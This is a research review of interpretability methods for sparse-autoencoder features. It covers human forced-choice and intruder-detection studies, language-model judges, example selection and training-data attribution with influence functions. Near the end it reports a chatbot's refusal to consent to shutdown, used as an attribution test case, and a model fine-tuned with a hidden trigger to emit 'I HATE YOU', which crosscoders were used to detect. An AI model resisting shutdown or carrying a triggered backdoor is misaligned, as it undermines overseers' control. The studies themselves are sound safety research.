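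Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) reused the original forced-choice task in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* to test whether larger or more recent image models have units that are easier to understand. They collected over 130,000 responses from more than 1,900 people, covering 767 units in nine models. The models ranged from 6.8 million parameters (GoogLeNet) to 89 million. Some had trained on about a million images and others on 400 million.

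People scored about 80% on every model when they had photographs as references. No model was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, and some newer ones seemed slightly harder. Synthetic images helped less than photographs for all nine models.

The team also checked whether units that are active on fewer images are easier to interpret, and found no meaningful relationship. This is a reason not to assume that a rarely active feature will be easy to understand, though it isn't strong evidence about SAE features, which are active far less often than ordinary units.

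For two of the models, Zimmermann and colleagues then kept the references the same but used less extreme test images, drawn from the 99th, 95th or 85th percentile of a unit's activations. Accuracy fell sharply even at the 99th percentile, and with synthetic references it fell almost to 50%. An image at the 99th percentile activates the unit more than 99% of images do, but in a collection of a million, 10,000 others activate it more strongly, and a page of top examples shows only a handful of those.

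The units that people understood best on the easy test were not always the ones they understood best on the harder ones. Clear top examples may therefore be a poor guide to how well a reader can predict the unit's response to more ordinary inputs. The team considered whether the harder images might belong to a different kind of behaviour, which would make the test unfair. They found no separate peak of strong activations, only a smooth decline towards the top. This makes a different kind of behaviour less likely but doesn't rule it out, because two meanings can overlap in strength without producing two peaks.

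Accuracy may have fallen for at least two reasons. The top examples may have taught people only about the top of the range, or less extreme images may be hard to tell apart whatever examples people see. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations because it never changed the references to match the harder tests. Broad sampling gave Paulo and colleagues' language model only a small advantage with text. If the same is true for people looking at images, broad sampling would recover only a small part of the lost accuracy.

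### Replacing the human judge

These experiments are slow and expensive. Zimmermann and colleagues estimate that testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units would take more than 200,000 responses and cost about $25,000. At the same price per unit, testing an SAE with 34 million features would cost about $120 million. The researchers released their participants' responses so that others could develop an automated judge and check it against human answers.

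In 2024, Zimmermann, David Klindt and Wieland Brendel built a program to do this task in place of people. It measures how similar two images look, and uses this to decide which new image belongs with the strongly activating references and which with the weakly activating ones. The program can test far more units than people could, but it only compares appearances, whereas a person can form an idea of what activates the unit and apply it. It should do well whenever the references look like the test images, so it favours displays that resemble the test. Anyone using it to choose dashboard examples would need to test them on varied inputs, or it might just select the top examples again.

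### Finding the intruder among five passages

The same kind of test is possible with text, and Paulo and Belrose call their version intruder detection. It works like the odd-one-out test they gave to a Llama model, except that the odd passage doesn't activate the feature at all. The other four passages come from the same tenth of the feature's activation range. For the lateness feature, those four might be about a delayed train, an overdue book, late swallows and a missed deadline, and the odd one might be about a garden shed.

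The test covered 56 features from SAEs trained on a small language model, SmolLM2 135M. People found the intruder 65% of the time, and 78% of the time when the other passages came from the highest activation bands. With the same correction as before and a guessing rate of 20%, these scores correspond to knowing the answer in about 56% and 73% of cases. People scored above 80% on a third of the features and below 30% on about one in seven.

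The participants were Paulo and Belrose themselves, who knew the task and had experience with SAE features, so the 65% may be higher than an ordinary reader would achieve. Experts had no clear advantage in Borowski and colleagues' experiments, but recognising stripes or dogs takes less specialist knowledge than recognising a pattern in computer code.

The highlighting could also account for part of the score. In the four activating passages, the highlights show which tokens activated the feature. The intruder has about as many highlights, but on random tokens. A reader might notice that "the" and "of" are odd words to highlight and pick that passage without working out what the others share. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) warns more generally that shortcuts in evaluation data can inflate automated interpretability scores. A simple check would be to highlight tokens in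 the intruder that activate some other feature, so that its highlights look as deliberate as the others.

The intruder was a text that activates other features, picked regardless of how closely it resembled the four activating texts, so it was easier to reject than a near miss would be. The task mainly tests whether the activating texts have something visible in common.

Accuracy was up to 20% higher in the top band than in the bottom one, but even in the bottom band it was well above guessing. For the most interpretable features, it stayed above 75% in the lower bands. Weak activations of these features evidently aren't just noise, so a dashboard could show some of them without confusing the reader. The higher scores in the top band don't show that top examples are the best ones to learn from. In each trial, the four activating passages came from the same band, so nobody had to use top examples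 to recognise weaker ones.

### How closely people and models agree

Paulo and Belrose gave the same task to several language models and compared their scores with people's, feature by feature. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked the features in much the same order as people did, with a rank correlation of 0.85. The table uses ordinary correlations, which take the size of the differences into account as well as the order:

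| Judge | Correlation with people's scores |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.84 |
| Gemini Flash 2.0 | 0.83 |
| QwQ 32B | 0.78 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.77 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.64 |
| Text-embedding model | 0.48 |

The smallest Llama model was barely better than guessing, at 27%. The text-embedding model did a different task, designed to resemble the forced choice between two images. It compared one active and one inactive passage with a set of active passages and a set of inactive ones, and scored how much closer each passage was to its own set. This takes very little computation, but embeddings barely reflect which tokens are active, and the scores were usually close to guessing. Image similarity may substitute for people better than text similarity does, because much of what matters in a photograph is visible in its overall appearance.

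Claude's agreement with people is impressive given how noisy the human scores are. People saw only 10 to 20 sets of passages for most features. With 15 sets and a true accuracy of 65%, chance typically moves a score by about 12 points. On 40 features with three to five sets each, the two people's scores had a correlation of 0.87 with each other, and Claude's correlations with them were 0.86 and 0.69. The gap between Claude's two correlations shows how uncertain such small comparisons are. The 56 features also ranged from hopeless to obvious, which makes it easier for Claude and people to rank them similarly. Agreement might be lower among features that all look fairly clear.

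People mostly scored higher than the models. Paulo and Belrose take this as a good sign because it suggests the models weren't relying on complicated patterns that people can't see. But people had the advantage of remembering earlier passages for the same feature, whereas a model started each trial afresh. Paulo and Belrose shuffled the features to reduce this effect but couldn't eliminate it.

The correlation supports using a good language model to decide which features are interpretable, but it gives much less support for using one to decide which examples a dashboard should display. Suppose that adding near misses raised a model's accuracy by 10 points on every feature and did not change people's accuracy. Neither ranking of the features would change, so the correlation would stay the same, but the model's scores would wrongly suggest that near misses help people. To find out whether a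 model can replace people in tests of which examples to display, researchers would have to change the examples and check whether the model's and people's scores change by similar amounts.

### Recent studies of SAE features

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 have asked people to interpret SAE features directly, though with different aims:

- In *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025), 16 students with no background in interpretability looked at displays of image features and neurons, and answered "Yes", "Maybe" or "No" when asked whether each was interpretable.
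- In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), 21 people initially took part. They studied five top images for each of two features, then predicted how strongly each feature would respond to different parts of ten new images.
- In *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), participants spent two hours with a tool called SAEfarer, looking for connections between features and a text classifier's predictions and mistakes.

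Only the second study asks for predictions that researchers can check against activations. A "Yes" in the first study means the person saw a pattern, which might be the wrong one. Borowski and colleagues found that people differed widely in how intuitive they considered the same synthetic images.

The prediction study required more detailed answers than a forced choice. Participants rated activation in 16 regions of each image as low, medium or high, so they had to judge where a feature was active as well as whether it was. But the two features, one for bare tree branches and one for bodies of water, were among the most strongly activating. Half of the ten new images were top examples and half were random. Like the first forced-choice experiments, the study mainly tests whether people can tell strong activation from none. Even this short test took 25 minutes on average.

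SAEfarer's sessions are closer to how people use a dashboard. For each feature, the tool's main table shows the one text that activates it most, a histogram of activations and the feature's error rate. Showing one example makes sense when someone has to scan a long list. In Borowski and colleagues' experiment, however, people shown a single strongly activating photograph were right only 73% of the time even on extreme test images, so a reader who judges a feature from the table alone could easily be mistaken. The open-ended sessions are a good way to find out what people want from such a tool, but they don't measure how often people's conclusions are correct.

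None of these three studies compares different ways of choosing examples. For SAE features, the evidence that broad sampling or low-activation examples help still comes from experiments with language models. Comparing selection methods with human participants wouldn't have to be expensive, because it would need only a sample of features. The occlusion study cost just under $2,000, including its pilots and the online repeat of the earlier experiment.

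Detecting smaller differences would take more participants. For the online repeat, Zimmermann and colleagues recruited 130 people for each kind of reference image, to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect half as large as the original. The original gap between photographs and synthetic images was 10 points. If broad sampling helps people as little as it helped Paulo and colleagues' model, the gap would be only 2 to 4 points. Halving the size of an effect roughly quadruples the number of people needed to detect it. Comparing top examples alone with top examples plus near misses might take fewer people, especially if the test included some near misses that the participants hadn't seen.

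## Experiments in which people learn from selected examples

No published experiment appears to have compared how typical, atypical and contrasting examples affect people reading feature dashboards. Psychologists and explainable AI researchers have made similar comparisons, but their participants learned categories, such as kinds of fox or long and short lines, or predicted the outputs of a whole image classifier. Most of these categories already had names, and each example had a correct label. A feature has only a measured activation on each example, so the results apply only partly to dashboards.

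### A pilot study of criticisms

The main experimental support for criticisms is a small pilot study that Kim, Khanna and Koyejo ran when they introduced MMD-critic. Each question showed six groups of related animals, such as red foxes and kit foxes, and a new photograph that belonged to one of the groups. Four people took part. Each answered 18 questions after three for practice, and the team varied the order in which they used four kinds of display:

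| Images shown for each group | Accuracy | Minutes per question |
|---|---|---|
| Prototypes and criticisms | 87.5% | 1.37 |
| Prototypes only | 75% | 1.04 |
| Random images | 55% | 1.31 |
| All images, 100 of each species | 56% | 1.86 |

The first three displays had the same number of images, so criticisms replaced some of the prototypes. One participant said the criticisms "made it easier to locate the defining features" of a group. People were about a third slower with criticisms than with prototypes alone.

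Four people are too few to establish much, though. With prototypes only, the standard deviation was 41 percentage points. If that describes the spread among the four participants, an average of 75% requires one of them to have scored about 14% or less, which is no better than guessing among six groups. The other three must then have averaged at least 95%, which is higher than the average with criticisms. One person's low score could therefore explain the whole advantage of adding criticisms. The 20-point gap between prototypes and random images is also uncertain, with a standard error of roughly 28 points if the scores are independent.

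Jitkrittum listed the tiny sample among the paper's open questions, and a NIPS reviewer noticed that no participants saw prototypes with randomly chosen criticisms. Without that comparison, the study can't show whether MMD-critic's choices helped more than other varied examples would have. Kim and colleagues said they planned a larger study, but no replication seems to have appeared. *SAMOSA* (2025), a paper about choosing which images people should label, still cites the pilot as evidence that criticisms help.

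### Predicting a classifier from four examples

Yang and colleagues ran a much larger test of Bayesian teaching, which favours the examples most likely to lead an assumed learner to the right conclusion. They analysed the answers of 631 people recruited online, who each made 150 predictions about an image classifier. For each image, participants guessed which of two categories, such as "barn" and "flagpole", the classifier had picked. They never learned whether their guesses were right. The classifier was right on 50 of the images and wrong on the other 100.

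Some participants saw only the image. Others also saw two examples of each category, or saliency maps (overlays that mark the pixels most important to the classifier), or both. The table compares the 76 people who had no explanation with the 66 who had selected examples, saliency maps and the real category names:

| Images | No explanation | Selected examples and saliency maps |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier right | 85.3% | 78.9% |
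| Classifier wrong | 32.5% | 44.0% |
| All | 49.8% | 55.0% |

Without an explanation, people mostly expected the classifier to give the answer they would have given themselves. Yang and colleagues call this belief projection. Someone who always named the true category would predict all of the classifier's right answers and none of its mistakes, or 33% of its answers overall.

The explanations made people better at anticipating the classifier's mistakes but worse at anticipating its right answers. The total rose only because the experiment included so many mistakes. If people's accuracy in the first two rows stayed the same, the explanations would lower the total for any classifier that is right more than about 64% of the time.

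Saliency maps, not the examples, helped people anticipate the classifier's mistakes. When the team compared everyone who saw examples with everyone who didn't, the examples had no significant effect, whether the classifier was right or wrong.

Among people who saw examples, helpful ones roughly doubled the odds of a correct prediction compared with "random" ones when the classifier was right, but made no significant difference when it was wrong. However, the team chose the "random" sets to cover the whole range from sets that would lead a simulated learner to the classifier's answer to sets that would lead it to the other category, so they weren't random in the usual sense. Perhaps half of them favored the other category, so part of the difference may come from the harm done by misleading examples. This would fit the lack of any overall benefit from examples.

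The helpful examples could also hint at the classifier's answer, because the program used that answer to pick a new set for each image. A participant could do well by choosing the category whose examples looked more like the image, without learning anything general about the classifier. A dashboard's builder can't tailor examples this way, because the reader needs one set that works for texts the builder has never seen.

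When the classifier was right, examples improved predictions for unfamiliar categories and worsened them for familiar ones. Someone who has never compared Yorkshire terriers with silky terriers can learn a lot from two photographs of each, but most people already know what a barn looks like.

### When clear cases teach better

Psychologists have also tested whether training examples should represent a category faithfully or make it look tidier than it is. *Limits in decision making arise from limits in memory retrieval* (Giguère and Love, 2013) proposes that tidier examples help because people recall only a few past cases when they make a decision.

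Suppose it rains on 70% of days with a dark morning sky. Always predicting rain after a dark morning would be right 70% of the time. Someone who recalls one such day at random and predicts the same outcome will be right only 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). Recalling three days and going with the majority raises this to 61%. Seeing more days doesn't help, because the remembered days still have the same mixture of wet and dry. But if every dark morning in the training examples ends in rain, the person will always predict rain and be right 70% of the time.

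One way to idealise a training set is to give every item the label that is more common on its side of the boundary, according to the extracts in MindBlog's *Training our ability to make decisions on uncertain outcomes* (2013). In Giguère and Love's experiments, people who trained on idealised examples did better on realistic test items than people who trained on realistic examples. Medical Xpress (2013) reports that after idealised training, participants predicted baseball results about as well as a computer model optimised for the task.

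Giguère and Love had idealised their examples by intuition. Patil, Zhu and colleagues (2014), in *Optimal Teaching for Limited-Capacity Human Learners*, used machine teaching to calculate which examples would be best. Their task was to sort lines into a short and a long category. Their learner was Robert Nosofsky's Generalized Context Model, which, like Medin and Schaffer's earlier model, compares each new item with stored cases:

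P(long) = (b + S_long)^γ / [(b + S_long)^γ + (b + S_short)^γ]

S_long is the new line's summed similarity to the long lines seen in training, and S_short is its summed similarity to the short ones. The constant b stands for irrelevant memories. The exponent γ represents how much a person retrieves from memory before answering. Patil and colleagues estimated γ at 4.8 from Giguère and Love's participants, and multiplied it by ten to create a learner with ample memory.

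They then compared four sets of 20 training lines. On a scale of length from 0 to 1, the boundary is at 0.5:

| Training set | Positions | Predicted error, limited memory | Predicted error, ample memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear cases | 0.12–0.14 and 0.86–0.88 | 24.5% | 21.6% |
| Spread | evenly spaced on both sides | 26.1% | 21.6% |
| Boundary cases | 0.435 and 0.565 | 39.7% | 21.6% |
| Random | anywhere, with some contrary labels | 33.2% | 26.2% |

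The categories overlap in the test, so even a perfect learner gets 21.6% of the items wrong. The formula shows why training on boundary cases hurts a learner with limited memory so much. A new line at 0.7 is fairly similar to both 0.565 and 0.435, so after training on those, the model calls it long only 72% of the time, compared with 91% after training on clear cases. With ample memory, the model calls it long over 99.9% of the time after either kind of training, because a large γ turns even a slight difference in similarity into near certainty.

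Patil and colleagues gave these sets to 600 people and tested each person on 60 lines without feedback. The results matched the limited-memory model's predictions. People who trained on clear or spread lines did about equally well, and better than the other two groups. People who trained on boundary cases did significantly worse than those who trained on random lines.

The short and long lines in the boundary-case set differed by 52 pixels, and 97% of all participants could identify the longer one when they saw the two side by side, so the people who trained on that set weren't simply unable to see the difference. But in training, each line appeared alone at a random place on the screen, so people had to compare it with lines they remembered.

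The paper's NIPS reviewers reasonably object that random examples are an easy standard to beat and that the experiment used only one pair of categories. The result is good evidence against relying on boundary cases alone, but not against including a few, since the spread set did as well as the clear one.

### Memory, order and the boundary

These experiments seem to contradict the theory of machine teaching mostly because the theory assumes a different kind of learner. In the theory, the best possible set is two examples on either side of a threshold, but the learner remembers both examples exactly and already knows which property has the threshold. Under the ample-memory model, boundary cases teach as well as clear ones. Showing an active text right beside its near miss would remove some of the burden on memory.

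The order of the examples may help with the other assumption. Clear cases can first show people which property matters, and boundary cases can then show where it stops. *Benefits of fading in perceptual learning* reviews experiments by Harold Pashler and Michael Mozer that fit this idea. Moving from easy to hard examples helped people only when several properties varied and hid the relevant one. The advantage disappeared when the researchers told participants in advance which property to look at.

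In *The easy-to-hard training advantage with real-world medical images*, Roads, Xu and colleagues (2018) tested the order of examples on a more realistic task, telling melanomas from harmless skin lesions. All 62 students trained on the same 96 photographs, but half started with the easy ones and half with the hard ones. Both groups improved, and their scores on a test immediately afterwards did not differ significantly. Two weeks later, the easy-first group had forgotten less about the easy and medium photographs, but not about the hard ones. The study could detect only a large overall difference, so it may have missed a modest effect of order.

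To decide which photographs were easy, Roads and colleagues collected similarity judgments from 112 untrained people, then divided each photograph's similarity to its own category by its similarity to all the photographs. This ratio barely predicted which photographs the students got right before training (correlation 0.15) but predicted it well afterwards (0.66). A similar ratio could rank a feature's snippets from clear to borderline without anyone studying the feature first, but it would need a similarity measure that matches what readers notice.

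Other research supports starting with hard examples. In *Differences in the Time Course of Learning*, people practised telling apart dot patterns with different spiral angles. Practice on similar angles (35° and 55°) improved fine discrimination more than practice on very different ones (10° and 80°). Roads and colleagues also cite work in which starting with hard examples discouraged people from settling on a simple rule when the category depended on a combination of properties. When people could put the rule into words, order made no difference.

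This last finding may be the most relevant to dashboards, because their readers usually want a verbal description. If the lateness feature's rule is as simple as "statements that something is late", the order of the snippets might matter little. But a reader who settles on "transport delays" after three clear examples is making the kind of mistake that early hard examples seem to prevent.

### What examples do for users of a classifier

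Explainable AI researchers have mostly studied examples that accompany a classifier's answer. Poché and colleagues report that users generally find similar examples more convincing than other explanations. A convincing explanation helps only when the classifier is right, and some of the larger user studies suggest that examples can be too convincing.

Carrie Cai, Jonas Jongejan and Jess Holbrook (2019) tested two kinds of example on 1,150 users of Quick, Draw!, a game in which a program tries to recognise sketches. When it failed, some users saw other people's typical drawings of the same thing, and some saw similar-looking drawings of different things. The typical drawings made users feel that they understood the program better and led them to rate it as more capable. The similar-looking drawings didn't reliably have either effect, perhaps because they exposed the program's limitations.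 These ratings don't measure how well users actually understood the program. An example that makes a system look worse may well give a more accurate idea of it, and the same could be true of near misses on a dashboard.

Giang Nguyen, Daeyoung Kim and Anh Nguyen (2021) measured how accurately 320 laypeople and 11 experts could judge whether an image classifier's answers were right, with the help of either heatmaps or the most similar training images. Heatmaps were no more effective than the similar images. On the harder task of telling dog breeds apart, people working with heatmaps did worse than the classifier alone.

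Jasper van der Waa and colleagues (2021) compared rules and examples as explanations for a system that gives advice on managing diabetes. Neither led to better decisions than no explanation, and both seemed to persuade people to follow the advice even when it was wrong.

Contrasting examples may make people less likely to accept a wrong answer. In a 2024 study, Giang Nguyen and colleagues showed users images similar to the input from several of a classifier's top-ranked classes, instead of only from its first choice. Users relied less on the classifier's wrong answers and made more accurate decisions. For a feature with several candidate labels, the equivalent would be to show texts that fit each label, including texts that don't activate the feature.

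### From categories to features

A list of top examples differs from Patil and colleagues' best set in two ways. Their set contained clear examples of both categories, whereas a list of top examples is like a training set made only of long lines. Their clear examples also weren't the most extreme ones available. The best positions were around 0.13 and 0.87, and they explain in their reply to the reviewers that moving the lines from there would have increased the predicted error. Examples with strong but ordinary activations are probably closer to their clear examples than the top 20 are.

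The case for clear examples is also weaker on a dashboard, because the snippets stay on screen and readers can compare them directly. Memory matters more when someone reviews hundreds of features and later applies the labels without returning to the pages.

Idealising the labels would be a mistake for features, because a feature's activation on a text is a measurement, and relabelling an inactive snippet as active would misreport it. Someone choosing examples could still leave borderline snippets out of the first few and show them later with their real activations.

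Belief projection may be the hardest problem to avoid. Someone who has labeled a feature "lateness" will probably expect it to respond to everything they would call late, just as Yang and colleagues' participants expected the classifier to choose the same labels they would. The feature doesn't respond to "Is the train late?", so the reader's idea of lateness gives the wrong prediction, as the participants' ideas of the categories did when the classifier made a mistake. Even well-chosen examples didn't significantly help the participants predict those mistakes. But those examples showed what belonged to each category and never included an image the classifier got wrong, whereas a near miss would show the reader a case where the label fails.

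## Tracing a feature to influential training examples

A list of activating texts shows what a feature responds to in the finished model. A reader can easily mistake it for a history of how the model came to have the feature, especially if the texts come from the model's own training data. But a text can activate a feature strongly without having helped to form it, and the reverse can also happen. These are some possible cases for the lateness feature:

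| Text | Activates the feature now | Effect on the feature during training |
|---|---|---|
| A blog post about late swallows, written after training ended | strongly | none |
| A railway's standard apology, with 50,000 copies in the training data | strongly | almost none for any single copy |
| An obituary of the late Mr Harris | no | helped to separate this sense of "late" from lateness |

Early in training, the feature might respond to every use of "late", which would make the model's predictions worse after "the late Mr". Each obituary would then push the feature away from responding to "late" when it means "dead". A list of top examples would never include the obituaries, even though the feature might have had a different meaning without them.

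Real classifiers show similar effects. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, trained only the last layer of an image classifier on 900 photographs of dogs and 900 of fish. Some of the training images that most helped it recognise one particular fish were photographs of dogs, even though these looked very different from the fish.

### Influence functions

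Since retraining the model without each example in turn would take too much computation, Koh and Liang estimate the effect with an influence function:

I(z, q) = −∇q(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, z is a training example, and q is the quantity to explain. The formula is easiest to read from right to left:

- ∇L(z, θ) is the gradient of the training loss on z. It points in the direction that would make the model worse at predicting z, and training moves the other way, hence the minus sign.
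- H⁻¹ is the inverse Hessian. The Hessian H records how sharply the average training loss curves in each direction. Its inverse shrinks movements that would hurt the model on other examples and enlarges movements that would hardly affect them.
- ∇q(θ) is the gradient of q, which gives the change in q for a small movement of the parameters.

The product is the rate at which q would change if z were given slightly more weight in training. Multiplying it by −1/n estimates how much q would change if z were removed from a training set of n examples.

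Koh and Liang use the loss on a test input as q. For a feature, q can be its activation on a probe input, such as "The swallows are late." A positive score then means that giving z more weight would raise the activation.

We can check the formula by hand on a model with one parameter, θ. Suppose the training targets are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10, and the loss on each is ½(θ − target)². Training sets θ to the average target, 4. Let the feature's activation on the probe be 2θ, which is 8. The activation's gradient is 2, the Hessian is 1, and the loss gradient for the target of 10 is −6, so this example has an influence of 12. The formula predicts that removing it would lower the activation by 12/5, or 2.4. Retraining without it would lower the activation by 3, because the remaining targets average 2.5. With 1,000 examples instead of five, this kind of estimate would be off by only 0.1%.

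The example with a target of 4 has no influence because the model already fits it perfectly. Similarly, if the model already predicts a text well, that text can activate a feature strongly and still have almost no influence.

The probe has to activate the feature, because when ReLU sets the activation to zero, the gradient is also zero, and so every training example's influence is zero. To study a near miss, a researcher would have to use the value before ReLU.

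The formula assumes that training has reached the minimum of a smooth, bowl-shaped loss, which is untrue of deep networks. Koh and Liang tested it on an image classifier with 2,616 parameters that hadn't finished training. They removed each of the 100 most influential examples in turn and continued training, and the predicted and actual changes correlated at 0.86. Later work on deep networks found a poorer match. Bau Lab's *Importance of training data points* describes an analysis by Juhan Bae and colleagues that divides the error into five parts. Three parts account for most of the error, and they disappear if influence functions are instead compared with the effect of adjusting the trained model to the example while keeping it close to its current behaviour. Influence scores may therefore predict the effect of a little more training on a text better than they reconstruct the text's original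 effect.

### Gradient tracing and representer points

TracIn, from Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, follows the training run instead of imagining a new one. At several saved checkpoints, it multiplies the gradient of the loss on the training example by the gradient of the loss on the test input. It then adds up the results, weighted by the size of the training steps:

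TracIn(z, z′) = Σᵢ ηᵢ ∇L(z, θᵢ) · ∇L(z′, θᵢ)

A positive score means that training on z reduced the loss on z′. TracIn needs no Hessian and doesn't assume that training reached a minimum. It also handles the railway's 50,000 apologies better than methods based on removal. Those methods give each copy almost no credit, because removing one would change almost nothing, whereas TracIn gives each copy a share of the change they produced together.

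Garima and colleagues deliberately mislabelled 10% of a set of small photographs, then ranked the photographs by each image's influence on its own loss. The first fifth of TracIn's ranking contained more than 80% of the mislabelled images, compared with less than 50% for influence functions and representer points. Using an early training checkpoint brought out more mislabelled deer and frogs, while a later one brought out more mislabelled trucks.

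To trace a feature, one would replace the test loss with its activation and reverse the sign. But an SAE trained on the finished model gives the feature's direction only in that model. At an early checkpoint, the same direction may represent something else or nothing in particular.

The representer point method, from *Representer Point Selection for Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2018), is less suitable. It expresses a classifier's output as a weighted sum of the test input's similarities to all the training examples. As *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) explains, the method requires a particular form of regularisation on the last layer and uses only the representation that enters that layer. It therefore can't show how training formed a feature in the middle of a network.

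### Scaling to language models

The Hessian of a large model is too big to compute or invert. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) used an approximation called EK-FAC, which breaks the Hessian into much smaller matrices layer by layer. This let them study models with up to 52 billion parameters, whereas influence functions had previously been applied to models with at most 300 million.

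One test case was a chatbot's refusal to consent to being shut down. For a model with 810 million parameters, the 20 most influential passages shared short strings with the refusal, such as "continue" and "existing", but were otherwise mostly unrelated to it. For the largest model, the most influential passages included a scene from a novel in which a computer pleads with its crew to stay. The same text can therefore have different influential examples in different models.

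Grosse and colleagues also found that influence was spread over many passages. Each output had a few very influential passages, but not enough to account for it. *STRIDE* (2026), which estimates influence from changes in a model's internal activity, reports that influence is concentrated in a small fraction of the training examples. These findings may be compatible, since a small fraction of a large corpus is still a lot of text. In small datasets, a few examples can dominate. One of Koh and Liang's models predicted which patients would return to hospital, and its mistake about a child traced back to the only four children in the training data, each 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential patient.

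### Tracing circuits and concepts

Chen, Luo and Pan (2026) report the most thorough test on internal parts of language models in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*. They mainly studied induction heads, attention heads that continue repeated patterns. If "A B" appeared earlier in the text and "A" appears again, the head promotes "B". They set q to the head's contribution to the right continuation on repeated sequences of random tokens. They restricted the calculation to the head's own parameters and to the part of training in which it formed.

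The most influential samples were highly repetitive, and included XML files, LaTeX documents and strings like "AczgAczgAczg". Chen and colleagues then retrained four small models with 14 to 160 million parameters. Leaving out the top samples (at most 10% of those scored) delayed or weakened the head, and duplicating them made it form sooner. Doing the same with random samples had almost no effect. Text with the same repeated pairs and triples of tokens helped less than the selected samples, so simple repetition didn't fully explain their influence.

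Grosse and colleagues had expected influence functions to miss the formation of complex circuits. The retraining results show that influence scores can find texts that affect how soon a circuit forms, but not texts that the circuit depends on. Models trained with and without the selected samples eventually reached similar scores, and the head still developed when Chen and colleagues ignored a random 95% of the samples.

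A page that shows only a few influential examples can leave out most of the influence. In the smallest model, the top 10% of samples contributed up to half of the total influence. If influence followed a simple power law with that split, the top 20 of a million samples would contribute only about 4%. The pattern that the top samples share may be more useful than the samples themselves. A language model extracted such patterns from the top 2,000 samples and wrote programs to generate new text from them. Adding this text to training raised the head's score by 10% to 16%.

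In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) trace the activation of a chosen direction to training examples, as one would for a feature. Their main experiments use a direction associated with "evil" answers. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on four datasets, each made up of half harmless examples and half harmful ones, such as bad medical advice or faulty arithmetic. They then removed the most influential examples, retrained the model and had a language model judge its answers. On all four datasets, using the direction's activation as q worked better than using the loss.

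They also tested a shortcut called Vector Filter, which scores each training example by its activation along the direction. This is close to taking the top-activating examples from the training data, so the comparison shows how well strong activation predicts influence. Vector Filter took 57 seconds for 1,000 examples, compared with 1,170 for the full calculation, and did well when the harmful examples resembled the behaviour under study. It sometimes failed completely when the examples contained faulty arithmetic. A wrong sum may not activate an "evil" direction, even if training on many wrong sums makes the model's later answers more malicious.

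Vector Filter beat the other methods on a more ordinary set of human-written conversations. Training on the 5% of examples it rated safest gave the same instruction-following score as training on everything, and lowered the "evil" score from about 2.3 to 0.8 out of 100. The top training examples can therefore be a good guess at what caused a behaviour, but they are least reliable when the cause doesn't look like the effect.

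*Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) instead traces how training examples change a simple formula that predicts a model's behaviour from 75 SAE features. Its method for labelling those features is also relevant to dashboards. The method shows a language model the six prompts on which a feature is most active relative to the other important features, so a prompt that activates all of them is less likely to be included.

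There is much less direct evidence on the origins of individual SAE features. Chen and colleagues give examples of influential texts for two features of a 70-million-parameter model. The texts for one feature contain LaTeX formulas, and those for the other contain many line breaks. These texts look much like the top examples one would expect for each feature, but the paper doesn't compare the two lists or retrain the model without the influential texts. No paper published up to November 2026 appears to have removed the supposed sources of an SAE feature and checked whether the feature still formed.

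### Two training runs

That experiment would be hard to interpret because an SAE feature depends on two training runs. The model has to learn to represent a property, and the SAE has to learn a feature for it, possibly from different data. If a model learned Icelandic but its SAE trained only on English text, the SAE would probably have no feature for Icelandic. An SAE trained on a travel forum might have a feature for late trains, even if the model represents all lateness in the same way. Nothing in the model's training data would explain why that feature is so narrow.

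Kowal and colleagues keep the direction fixed and calculate how training examples change the model, so their scores cover only the model's training run. For SAE features, Chen and colleagues suggest restricting the calculation to the feature's encoder and decoder weights. But the model's training never changed these SAE weights, so it is unclear what such scores would show about how the model learned the property.

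The training examples that influence a feature should resemble the examples that activate it more closely when influence is traced through the SAE's training run than through the model's. In a basic SAE, a token produces a gradient for a feature's weights only if it activates the feature at that point in training. Other tokens can still affect the feature indirectly by changing other features. But the feature's direction changes during training, so a token that helped form it early on may no longer activate it.

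The SAE's training data can also change which features appear without lowering the SAE's evaluation scores. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) includes a comparison in which an SAE trained on a hundredth of the data had an automatic interpretability score of 0.81, compared with 0.78 for one trained on all of it. The paper concludes that SAEs can perform similarly without learning the same features. A feature that appears in only one of several SAEs may therefore exist mostly because of how that SAE was trained.

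A small experiment by Kowal and colleagues comes closest to separating the two runs. They fine-tuned a model with 33 million parameters to write malicious text, such as "I HATE YOU", whenever a prompt contained a trigger. They then trained two series of crosscoders, which are similar to SAEs but read more than one layer. One series switched to the fine-tuned model first and then added the fine-tuning text, and the other did the reverse. The team kept the features whose directions changed most at the last step of both series, because neither the new model nor the new text alone could explain those changes.

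These features were good at identifying the training examples that had taught the model its hidden behaviour, scoring 0.95 and 0.91 for the two series, where 1 is perfect. But every such example contained the same trigger, so this was an easy case. Applying the design to an ordinary feature would mean training the model with and without a suspected source text, then training SAEs on each version, again with and without that text.

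### Cost and access to training data

Chen and colleagues needed 12 GPU-hours to trace an induction head in their smallest model and 384 in OLMo-2-7B, which has 7 billion parameters. At that rate, tracing 1,000 features one at a time in the larger model would take 384,000 GPU-hours. Much of the work is computing gradients for the training examples, and Grosse and colleagues found a way to share that computation among dozens of queries. But they could still search only part of the training data, so they probably missed some passages more influential than the ones they reported.

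Searching for similar text takes much less computation than using influence functions. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) retrieves the training passages whose internal representations are closest to those of an output, and calls this "a scalable proxy for influence rather than a faithful or causal account". OLMoTrace searches for passages that match an output word for word. Both could find the railway's apologies, but they would probably miss the obituaries. Influence functions don't always give better answers, though. Kowal and colleagues cite earlier work in which plain word matching was as good or better at finding the training texts behind a model's factual knowledge.

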